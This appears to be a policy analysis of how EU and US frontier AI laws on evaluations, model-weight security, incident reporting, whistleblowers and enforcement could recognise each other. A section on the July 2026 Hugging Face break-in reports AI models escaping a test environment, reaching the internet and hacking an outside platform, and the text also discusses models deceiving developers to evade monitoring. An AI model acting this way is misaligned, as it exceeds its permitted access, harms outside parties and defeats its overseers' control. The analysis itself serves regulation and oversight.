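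Classified tests pose a different problem. If the NSA secretly tested a model's hacking abilities and concluded that they were below its threshold, the AI Office could not see the tasks, the score or the threshold. A 2007 agreement between the EU and the United States protects the classified information they exchange, but it does not oblige either side to share any. If the United States did share an alarming result, the AI Office would find it hard to restrict the model on that basis, because the developer could challenge the decision in court and ask to see the evidence.

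*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) argues that the two institutes should share some kinds of information with the network, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. When a test contains dangerous material, ISED suggests describing how the evaluators built and validated it, perhaps with invented examples. An agency could also run its secret test on an open model that other countries had already examined and release only that score, so that those countries have a point of comparison.

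Laboratories that test a model before release usually owe its developer confidentiality, so they may need its permission before sending results abroad. They also keep their test questions secret, because a developer that obtained them could train its model on the answers. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues for protecting both sides' secrets, partly through cryptography and special hardware.

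*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind has begun to try evaluations in which the developer cannot see the questions and the evaluator cannot see the model's inner workings. This could make companies more willing to accept foreign evaluators. But if only a score leaves the secure environment, nobody can read the transcripts, which the institutes in the 2024 pilot needed to find their mistake.

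### Sharing records instead of verdicts

Whether a laboratory judges a model safe depends partly on how much risk it considers acceptable. If it shares its observations rather than its conclusion, the two countries only have to agree on whether it ran the test properly.

Records also let outsiders find mistakes. In their analysis of the hacking tests, Seah and colleagues attribute the drop in performance at high randomness settings to one model, but in their summary they attribute it to the other. Readers can catch this mistake because the analysis is public. After the Mythos 5 incident, the UK institute and Anthropic each investigated the model's behaviour and published an account on the same day, so a foreign regulator doesn't have to rely on either alone.

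ISED says evaluators should report at least the purpose of the test, the method, the model's exact version and settings, the uncertainty and any conflicts of interest. NAAIMES adds that they should keep complete logs, including those of any AI judge. Some of this is dangerous to publish, because a full record of how testers got past a model's safeguards would show others how to do it. ISED therefore proposes different levels of detail for the public, trusted governments and the developer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, takes a similar approach to biological safety evaluations in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*.

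A more practical objection is that few regulators have the staff to read the records. One round of the easier hacking tests in 2025 produced 790 attempts for each model. The AI Office can demand documents from developers but not from a foreign government's laboratory, and it would have little use for thousands of transcripts that its staff had no time to read.

A regulator could still learn a good deal from a small sample. If technical faults affected 13% of a model's failed attempts, as the keyword search suggested for one model in 2025, an official who read 20 randomly chosen failures would have a 94% chance of finding at least one such fault.

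## Can shared technical standards stand in for each other's laws?

Two governments don't have to judge each other's laws if both laws accept the same technical standard. If the EU and the United States accepted the same standard for guarding model weights, for example, a developer that met it would satisfy both. The WTO agreement on technical barriers to trade encourages this. Under it, members should base their technical regulations on international standards where these exist, unless a standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for the purpose.

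### How a standard gains legal effect in Europe

A standard is voluntary until a law gives it some effect. In the EU, the European Commission first asks one of three European standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC or ETSI, to write a standard that supports a particular law. National members comment on the draft during the enquiry stage and normally hold a formal vote on the final text. According to its *General FAQ* on the AI Act, the Commission then reviews whether the published standard accurately reflects the law. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

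Under Article 40 of the AI Act, the citation creates a presumption of conformity, so regulators must presume that a high-risk system built to the cited standard meets the requirements that the standard covers. A regulator can still rebut the presumption, but it has to find evidence that the product breaks the law, whereas a company that doesn't follow the standard has to show that its own methods are good enough. The Commission therefore slightly overstates the effect when it describes manufacturers who rely on cited standards as "automatically deemed compliant" in a reply published by the European Ombudsman. A company in San Francisco gets the same presumption as one in Munich, without any recognition agreement between their governments.

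Work on the European standards has gone slowly. The Commission asked for AI standards on ten subjects in May 2023. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, reported that committees were struggling to agree even on which new standards to write. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC gave six late drafts to a small drafting group and allowed standards to skip the formal vote if the enquiry went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this as exceptional and temporary. If a standard skips the vote, comments from the enquiry have to wait for its next version, so the first version may contain faults that somebody has already pointed out.

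EN 18286 was the first standard to appear, in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that it covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires of companies providing high-risk AI. The standard gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, almost three and a half years after the Commission's request.

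A frontier developer gains nothing from this standard for its models. Article 40 (European Union, 2024) requires the Commission to request standards for high-risk systems and, "as applicable", for general-purpose models. The JRC brief notes that the Commission left those models out of its request. MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission has delayed standards for them to test the Code of Practice first. A signatory can use the Code to explain how it complies, but the AI Office doesn't have to presume that it does. The European Union's Digital Omnibus acknowledges that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity".

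Waiting to request a frontier standard is defensible. If the Commission requested one today and the work took as long as it did for EN 18286, the standard would gain legal effect in spring 2030, by which time the models it described would be long obsolete.

### Risk to the company or risk to people?

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI published in December 2023, sets out how an organisation should write an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and monitor its systems. Auditors in many countries certify companies against it. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework covers similar topics under the headings govern, map, measure and manage. The framework is voluntary and designed for organisations of any size in any sector.

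The JRC concluded that ISO/IEC 42001 is "not aligned in objectives and approach" with the AI Act. International AI standards tend to protect the aims of the organisation that uses AI, while the act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Suppose a company sells software that sorts job applications, and the software wrongly rejects one in fifty good applicants over 50. The company risks a few complaints and perhaps a lost customer, which its managers might reasonably accept, but the applicants risk missing out on a job. The act requires the company to deal with the risk to applicants even if nobody complains.

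The contrast is a little less sharp than the JRC's wording suggests, because ISO/IEC 42001 also calls for organisations to assess how their AI affects individuals and society. However, both it and the NIST framework let organisations decide how much harm to tolerate. Under the NIST framework, organisations determine their own risk tolerance and demonstrate that the remaining risk stays within it. A company with a high tolerance could therefore follow both documents fully.

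The drafters of EN 18286 therefore could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, but they tried to use it. adamleonsmith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* explains that "quality" in the draft meant compliance with the AI Act's obligations. CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* adds that an annex mapped the draft's requirements to ISO/IEC 42001, so that most organisations could adapt their existing systems instead of rebuilding them. This saves work for a company with an ISO certificate, but the certificate gives it no presumption of conformity in Europe.

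### What a crosswalk captures

This kind of annex is a crosswalk, a table that matches parts of one document to parts of another. Singapore and the United States published one in 2023 for their AI frameworks. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework* describes it as a guide to how adopting one framework can help meet the other's criteria.

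The crosswalk between NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 came from Microsoft. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* page warns that listing a crosswalk does not mean that NIST endorses the other document or that either document fully covers the other.

Under Measure 2.7 of the NIST framework, organisations evaluate and document the security and resilience of an AI system. The crosswalk on NIST's website matches this to seven parts of a late draft of ISO/IEC 42001, including those on responsibilities, design documents, impact assessment and alignment with other company policies. An auditor can use these matches to avoid repeating work. She needn't check again that somebody is responsible for the system and that the design documents exist if she has already done so for an ISO certificate.

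But none of the seven headings covers keeping intruders out. Companies usually manage that under a separate standard, ISO/IEC 27001, which the crosswalk doesn't mention in this row. The row also doesn't specify how strong an attacker the system should withstand. A developer that kept its weights in a guarded vault and one that kept them on a laptop could both produce the matching documents. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions that developers sometimes still store weights on researchers' own machines.

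Some crosswalks are much looser. In a 2023 draft comparing its framework with the proposed AI Act, NIST matched the heading "Safe" to the single word "Safety".

### Five levels of attacker

Security standards for model weights are easier to compare across countries if they define each level of security by the attackers it should stop. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, defines five such levels (SL1 to SL5). According to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, the report identified 38 distinct methods of attack and estimated which kinds of attacker could use each.

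| Level | Attacker the system should probably stop | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
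| SL5 | One of the most capable states, treating the theft as a top priority | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Regulators in Brussels and Sacramento could both require SL3 and mean roughly the same thing, even if developers met it with different equipment.

No developer has publicly claimed to be close to SL5, and a standard for it is at an early stage. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project in which more than 50 participants, including AI developers, chip providers and national-security leaders, are working on one. *Security Architecture* describes one control in an early SL5 standard, a physical limit on how fast data can leave the enclave that holds the model weights. The limit would hold even if a thief had defeated the software defences. If the weights take up two terabytes and the connection carries one megabyte per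 second, copying them out would take 23 days. The same connection could still send users about a million characters of text every second.

Knowledge of how to build models is also worth stealing, because a foreign government that obtained it might be able to train a comparable model without the original weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same approach to this knowledge and lists 44 methods of attack. A thief could get the knowledge from source code, a glimpse of a screen or a short conversation with an engineer.

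### How three texts protect the same weights

The EU's Code of Practice, SB 53, and the FRONTIER Act bill do not require a RAND security level, though the Code comes closest. An earlier draft of the Code named SL3, but under the final version each signatory instead sets a security goal that specifies which attackers it intends to stop, including insiders, non-state outsiders, and any others it expects. The Code's controls include encryption, access logs, and background checks on staff who could access the model weights. A developer may replace many of these controls with others that achieve the same objectives.

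The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers this much more briefly. A large developer must describe in its framework its approach to "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". It must also describe how it incorporates national and international standards, but the law doesn't specify which ones, and following a standard creates no presumption of compliance.

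The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has almost the same wording but omits the reference to internal and external parties and replaces "unreleased" with "nonpublic", which is clearer. If a company lets the public use a model through a website but not download its weights, a lawyer might argue that the model is no longer "unreleased", but its weights are plainly still "nonpublic".

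| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | FRONTIER Act bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights covered | Those not available for download, unless a downloadable model is more capable | "Unreleased" weights | "Nonpublic" weights |
| Attackers named | Insiders, non-state outsiders, others the developer expects | "Internal or external parties" | None |
| Specific controls | Yes | None | None in the bill, but regulations could add them |
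| Who judges whether security is adequate | AI Office | Mainly the developer | Licensed assessor, for the largest developers |

Suppose a large developer states in its framework that it aims to stop opportunistic hackers, roughly SL2, and does so. It would probably comply with SB 53, because it has described its practices and followed them, but it would fall short of the Code, which calls for protection against insiders and serious criminals. Under the FRONTIER Act, compliance would depend on the minimum requirements that the Commerce Department's new under secretary would have 180 days to issue. Those regulations could require a particular security level, and they are the most obvious place for the United States to adopt a standard that Europe also used.

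Newer technical documents give more detail on controls than on how strong an attacker to expect. In April 2025 ETSI published baseline security requirements for AI, which it later turned into a European standard, EN 304 223. Their 13 principles cover a system from design to retirement, but they are meant for AI systems in general, most of which are unlikely targets for a foreign intelligence agency.

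NIST has drafted a profile that applies general cybersecurity practice to AI and plans "overlays" that adjust the US government's catalogue of security controls, according to a note by Farmer and Abutouq for the law firm Wilson Elser. A catalogue helps two regulators check that they mean the same thing by terms such as "access control", but they would still have to agree on which controls a frontier developer needs.

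The draft European cybersecurity standard for the AI Act, prEN 18282, went to enquiry in May 2026, more than eight months late. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* page lists a planned publication date of 12 January 2027. The draft is meant to provide objective criteria for deciding whether a security measure achieves its goal, which could also be useful to foreign regulators. However, it supports the Act's rules for high-risk systems. A frontier developer could use it as a guide, but following it would not create a presumption that the developer's model weights were secure enough under Article 55.

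### When the same level means different things

Even if the EU and the United States overcame all of this and both required SL4, they would still have to decide which states the developer should be able to stop. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* presents the highest level as an American national goal. The *Security Architecture* document calls for secure facilities that meet part of a US intelligence directive, and for network encryption that follows an NSA rule and meets a US government standard.

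Those are sensible choices for a developer in California that is worried about China or Russia. A European government might also want protection from American surveillance, and a Chinese developer certainly would. A facility that the NSA helped to design could meet SL4 against every state except the United States. An agreement between allies could leave their own agencies off the list of attackers, but the dispute over European cloud certificates suggests that some EU governments would object.

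Staff vetting is another problem because a developer can't reach the higher levels without checking the people who handle its weights, and many governments consider nationality in that check. American security clearances normally go only to US citizens. US law otherwise limits employers' freedom to prefer citizens, unless a law or government contract requires it. In the EU, an employer generally cannot reject a citizen of another member state because of nationality, and may process criminal records only where EU or national law allows it.

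For example, a developer with offices in San Francisco and Paris might want to give a Polish engineer access to its model weights. If the American office required a clearance, she could not work there. In Paris, the company could not normally reject her for being Polish, and it might not be allowed to run the same criminal-record check as in California. The developer could describe staff at both offices as "vetted" even though they had passed quite different checks. If both offices held the same weights, a thief would target the one with weaker checks.

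US export controls can also stop a foreign assessor from seeing the evidence. If a German assessor wanted to see controlled drawings of a secure data centre in Texas, the developer would need a licence to show them to her. The June 2026 directive against Anthropic would have kept almost any assessor the AI Office sent from even using the two models it covered. The EU has its own controls on exporting sensitive technology, so an American assessor in Paris could face the same obstacle.

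Developers also have good reason to keep their defences secret, since a detailed description would help an attacker. SB 53 lets them redact published documents to protect their cybersecurity or "the national security of the United States", but they must keep the full version for five years. The FRONTIER Act would allow similar redactions but require developers to send the unredacted version to the under secretary. It would also let developers make auditors read documents on the premises and forbid them from taking notes.

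The EU's Code gives the AI Office access to a signatory's full framework, except where national-security law requires redactions. For an American developer close to SL5, those redactions could cover much of what the AI Office most needs to check. American officials might then have the complete document, while the AI Office would have only those officials' assurance that it was satisfactory. The AI Office might accept that assurance, but it would be trusting another government's judgement, which a shared standard was meant to make unnecessary.

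### Process and outcome

Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) make the general case for common AI standards in *Position*. They argue that laws should define acceptable behaviour and standards should specify how companies demonstrate it. They point to the EU's data-protection law, which sets broad duties that companies have often implemented using ISO/IEC 27001.

They also describe how software "bills of materials", lists of the components in a program, spread without a treaty because the US government began to require them from suppliers. The same approach could work for securing model weights. If American and European agencies both bought AI only from developers that had reached SL3, most leading developers would have a strong reason to reach it, whatever their legislatures did.

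Wasi and colleagues propose a machine-readable label that lists a model's bias, energy use and data sources. Such a label could save companies from submitting the same information to several regulators, but it would show little about whether someone could steal the model's weights.

They also concede the main objection to relying on existing standards. ISO/IEC 27001 governs how a company manages information security, but an AI standard must also cover how a model behaves, and a model can respond to a new prompt in ways that nobody tested for certification. A management standard is better suited to protecting model weights, but even there a certificate may prove little. The company chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers, so it could certify its London office while keeping the weights in Nevada. It also selects controls based on its own risk assessment.

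The JRC says standards should set specific security objectives and explain how to verify them through testing. For model weights, the obvious test is to hire people to try to steal them. This is realistic at SL3, because ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million could make a serious attempt. A foreign regulator could then read what they tried and how far they got.

Nobody can run a realistic test of defences at SL5. *Threat Model*, another part of the SL5 standard, describes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, up to $1 billion, and access that a state has built up over decades. No testing company has those resources, and a real attacker might also bribe or threaten employees, which testers are not allowed to do. Assessors can test individual parts of the defence, such as the limit on data leaving the enclave, but they have to inspect the controls and judge whether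 the defence as a whole would be enough. Shared standards can therefore support mutual recognition better at SL3, where regulators can exchange test results, than at SL5, where they would have to rely on each other's judgement of defences they may not be allowed to see.

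## Which safety requirements cannot be matched across regimes?

If the EU accepted compliance with American frontier AI law as compliance with Article 55 of the AI Act and the Code of Practice, some EU requirements would be preserved, because American law requires much the same thing. Others would be weakened, because the American rule covers fewer cases or requires developers to tell officials less. A few have no American counterpart, so developers relying on recognition would no longer have to meet them. If recognition were mutual, California would also lose some requirements that the EU does not have.

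### Which models the rules cover

The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is unusually capable. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act bill start at 10²⁶, ten times higher. SB 53, in the text that the California Legislature passed, counts the operations used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) as well as for the original training run.

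The tenfold gap matters in practice. The Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) says that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X in early December that the company had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic later confirmed that this count includes reinforcement learning, so that training does not push the models over California's threshold. A commenter there replied that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still be above it.

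If Europe accepted the American definition, none of the Article 55 duties would apply to a model trained with 4 × 10²⁵ operations. Its developer would no longer have to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents or secure the weights. The developer would still have to meet the duties that apply to every general-purpose model, such as summarizing the training data, but these do little to prevent a catastrophe.

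California's SB 53 would not fill the gap. A company that has trained one model above 10²⁶ operations is a frontier developer, but its safety framework and incident reports only have to cover its frontier models. The law encourages it to report incidents involving smaller models but does not require it to.

Accepting American duties while keeping the European threshold would not solve the problem. The developer of the 4 × 10²⁵ model has no American duty to comply with, so Europe would have no compliance to recognise. Europe could rely only on developers that voluntarily apply their American frameworks to all their models.

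Neither number will stay useful for long. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in about 15 months. The power to change a threshold may therefore matter more than its current level. The European Commission can adjust the EU threshold without a new act of parliament. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the legislature every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the under secretary raise the threshold but not lower it. The bill would also require the under secretary to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are mainly a reason to lower the threshold.

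### A theft with no victim yet

At nine in the morning on Monday, 1 March 2027, a developer learns that someone has copied the weights of a model above every threshold. So far the thieves have not hurt anyone.

Under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer whose model weights are stolen has five days to send the AI Office a first report, because the Code lists such theft as a serious cybersecurity breach. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. A company outside the Code could more easily dispute that it must report the theft, because the AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious harm to property or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The company could say that the theft has not led to any of these yet, and the AI Office could answer that losing control of weights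 worth billions is itself a serious harm to property.

Under SB 53, unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft, is a reportable critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If thieves later use the model to attack a hospital and a patient dies, the theft becomes reportable, and the developer has 15 days to report it after discovering the connection. The developer may never discover it, because attackers rarely disclose which model they used.

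New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, instead of California's 15 days. But New York took most of its definitions from California when it amended the act in early 2026, and it appears to have kept the injury condition. The shorter deadline would not help with incidents that this condition excludes from reporting.

The FRONTIER Act bill omits the condition. Its 72-hour period starts when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

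| | Must the developer report the theft? | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | Saturday 6 March | AI Office |
| California SB 53 | Only if it causes death or injury | 15 days after discovering a reportable incident | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | Apparently only if it causes death or injury | 72 hours for a reportable incident | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
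| FRONTIER Act bill | Yes | Thursday 4 March | Commerce Department |

If the AI Office had accepted SB 53 reporting in place of the Code's, it would receive no report in March. Under the bill, the developer would report two days sooner than in Europe, but to another government. State attorneys general could get those reports on request, and access would otherwise be limited to people with a specific need to know. SB 53 lets Californian officials pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it does not list foreign regulators.

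Redrafting could fix nearly all of this. California could delete the words "that results in death or bodily injury" and add the AI Office to the list of recipients. However, the wider definition could require companies to report minor incidents. The bill covers any "unauthorized access" to weights, so an engineer who opened the wrong folder might trigger a federal report. The Code avoids this by covering only serious breaches.

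### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 tested these definitions. Two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 agents, or running copies of the models, took part in the attack. OpenAI itself disclosed the incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the incident fell outside California's disclosure rules. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

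This is because SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Nobody stole OpenAI's weights, and the loss of control did not injure anyone. An autonomous cyberattack counts as a catastrophe only if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

The closest fit was the remaining kind, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. SB 53 excludes evaluations designed to elicit such deception, but OpenAI was testing hacking ability, so the exclusion might not have applied. The state could have argued that agents coordinating an escape through an unsanctioned message board were deceiving OpenAI, but it would have had to show that breaking out is deception and not just disobedience.

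The FRONTIER Act bill would probably have covered the incident, because it makes any loss of control reportable. But it does not define "loss of control", and a company could argue that it had not lost control of a model it was able to switch off.

The AI Act lets the European Commission demand information from a provider to check its compliance, whether or not an incident was reportable. SB 53 gives no Californian official a comparable power. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a news report that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many recent incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their security and risk assessments. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

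On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models in training or evaluation. The Next Web reports that the company wanted developers to monitor for "conduct that could bypass a third party’s security controls" and compromise confidential information. The July break-in would closely fit that wording. But the legislative session ended ten days later, and SB 53's definition of an incident does not appear to have changed.

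California has also passed two laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, that create a state-recognised framework for AI auditors and independent verification organisations, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). They give the state the beginnings of a system for supervising assessors, which it lacked when SB 53 passed. In September Governor Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on AI safety, and its recitals mention AI agents that had worked, sometimes together, to defeat companies' security protocols. Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026) reports that the order revives parts of a bill he vetoed in 2024, including a "kill switch". In November his office announced next steps on mandatory standards in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

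The state also sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). California can therefore pursue a developer over an incident that SB 53 did not make reportable. But the suit came about four months after the break-in, and an incident report is meant to reach officials while they can still act.

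### Which harms count

California's SB 53 covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition only includes incidents in which the model helps make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

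The AI Act's definition of systemic risk is much broader and includes serious effects on public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code lists four risks that every signatory has to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It also requires signatories to look for others.

Recognition would work best for the three of the Code's four named risks that overlap with California's list. For example, a careful experiment on whether a model helps novices grow a pathogen is equally useful in California and the EU. The fourth risk, manipulation, has no close American counterpart. If a model secretly persuaded a million voters with invented stories, the result would not count as a catastrophe under SB 53 unless it also led to mass injury or enormous property damage through one of the routes listed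 in the law.

The single-incident condition also excludes harm that accumulates across incidents. If a model contributed to 30 deaths in each of ten incidents, 300 people would die, but no incident would reach California's threshold.

American officials could not report on fundamental rights for Europe, because it is up to European authorities and courts to decide whether, for example, a model has led to a breach of EU discrimination law. Congress could write similar rights into the FRONTIER Act, but that would change the law's purpose, and Europe could not expect such a change as part of a recognition agreement.

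Each side also makes an exception for its own government. The AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. If Europe accepted California's definition, an American intelligence operation that used a frontier model against a European network would not count as a catastrophic risk, provided it was lawful under American law.

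### How much risk is acceptable?

SB 53 lets the developer decide how much risk is acceptable, as long as it publishes how it sets its thresholds and follows its framework. The Code also lets the developer set the risk levels, but the developer must define them largely by what the model can do, leave a safety margin, and hold back a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. The AI Office can challenge the developer's reasoning.

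The FRONTIER Act bill would require licensed assessors to judge whether the largest developers' models bring more benefit than catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $200 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion. The expected loss is $100 billion, half the benefit, so the model passes. A regulator that tolerated at most a 0.1% chance of such a catastrophe would reject it.

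The bill's test allows a more useful model to be more dangerous. A model with $200 billion in benefits could pass with any chance of catastrophe below 2%. If its benefits doubled, the limit would rise to 4%. The people at risk might not share in the gains, since much of the benefit could go to American companies and their customers while part of the harm fell in Europe.

There is a sensible case for weighing benefits, since a fixed ceiling could block a model that saved far more lives than it endangered. EU law itself weighs benefits against risks when it regulates medical devices. But someone who knows the probability of a catastrophe still has to decide whether the benefits justify the risk. The AI Office could use the American assessor's estimate of the risk, but accepting the verdict would also mean accepting the American trade-off.

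### Models that never leave the company

American law requires more than European law for models used only by the developer's own staff. The AI Act's duties begin when a developer places a model on the European market. A recital excludes models used purely for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The Code also commits signatories to assessing risks before release, but it applies to models that are on the market or intended for it.

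SB 53 requires large developers to manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of that risk. According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, these summaries are confidential and due every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. The FRONTIER Act bill would require similar summaries, extend its assessors' reviews to internal use, and let the secretary of commerce suspend that use in an emergency.

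If California accepted compliance with the European Code instead, as OpenAI once asked, its officials could lose these summaries. The summaries matter more as companies hold back stronger models. 机器之心 describes three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026, the last of which scored well above the company's best public model. The Hugging Face break-in showed that a model can harm outsiders before its release.

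The EU could amend the AI Act to cover internal models. But its usual threat, closing its market, gives it little leverage over a model that the developer does not sell. If the model ran only in Nevada, the AI Office would need American help to inspect it or shut it down.

### Publication and whistleblowers

American law is also stricter about publication. Under SB 53, large developers publish their frameworks and risk summaries, whereas signatories of the Code send theirs to the AI Office and publish summaries only when needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. If California accepted European compliance, researchers and journalists might see very little about a model, even though the AI Office would know a great deal about it. An agreement could prevent this by leaving each side's publication duties in place.

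Whistleblower protection is harder to match across regimes. California's special protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Employees who do qualify have substantial protection, because once an employee shows that her disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

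The EU's whistleblower directive, which applies to breaches of the AI Act, protects a wider group than SB 53 does, including contractors, former staff and job applicants. If a software engineer who builds products in San Francisco learned by chance that her company had skipped a safety test, she would fall outside SB 53's special protections, though California's general whistleblower law might help her if she went to an American authority. The directive would protect a colleague doing the same job in Dublin if he told the AI Office.

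Even a safety specialist in San Francisco might not be protected if she reported a concern to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53 protects disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but it does not mention foreign regulators. California could add the AI Office to that list and extend protection to more employees. Californian courts would still have to decide whether to reinstate her, because the EU cannot easily protect an employee from dismissal in another country.

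The July text of the FRONTIER Act bill has no whistleblower section. The bill would probably leave California's protections in force, since it overrides only state rules about what developers disclose. But a European regulator that accepted the federal act alone would be accepting a system without whistleblower rules.

### Who can inspect or withdraw a model?

The AI Office can demand documents, test a model and order a developer to withdraw it, but SB 53 gives California none of these powers. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Several months later, California learned about the Hugging Face break-in because OpenAI chose to reveal it.

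The FRONTIER Act bill, with its licensed assessors and emergency orders, is closer to European law. An American order would reach further than a European one in one respect, because it would normally also cover later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs, so a developer could not escape it by training a near-copy.

But the secretary of commerce could issue such an order only if a catastrophe were imminent. If a model steadily manipulated vulnerable people without threatening mass death, the AI Office could order its withdrawal from Europe, but the secretary could not act. The bill also gives foreign governments no way to request an order. If the AI Office had promised to rely on American enforcement, it would have to wait for American officials to recognize the danger and act.

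European victims could also lose the chance to hold a careless assessor liable, which victims in the breast-implant cases had. The bill would make licensed assessors immune from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed, except where wilful misconduct led to death or serious injury.

It is less clear how much Europe would give up in practice. The AI Office has had its enforcement powers only since August and does not appear to have withdrawn a model from the market. Uuk describes an open letter urging EU leaders to follow up the Commission's questions with the full range of measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. The signatories also warn that the most demanding European duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. Europe's legal powers are much stronger than California's, but powers that go unused protect people mainly by making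 developers more careful.

### Wording, purpose and power

A legislature can fix differences in wording without changing its law's purpose or which government enforces it. Differences in purpose or government authority are harder to fix, because one side would have to adopt the other's aims or let foreign officials act in its place.

| Requirement | Result if Europe accepts American compliance | Main obstacle |
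|---|---|---|
| Tests for weapons, hacking and loss of control | Matches for models above 10²⁶ | Wording |
| Duties for models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ | No match | Wording |
| Reporting stolen weights | Matches with loss under SB 53; close match under the bill, apart from the recipient | Wording |
| Fundamental rights and manipulation | No match | Purpose |
| Acceptable level of risk | No match | Purpose |
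| Internal use | American rules ask for more | Power |
| Publication | American rules ask for more | Wording |
| Whistleblower protection | Matches with loss under SB 53; no match under the bill | Wording and power |
| Inspection and withdrawal | No match under SB 53; matches with loss under the bill | Power |

Some wording may still be hard to change. California kept its injury condition even after the July break-in, when the country's best-known developer was asking for a tougher law. But the purpose of SB 53 does not require that condition. According to the law's findings, the government needs timely incident reports to respond to emerging risks.

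### Would anyone miss the lost duties?

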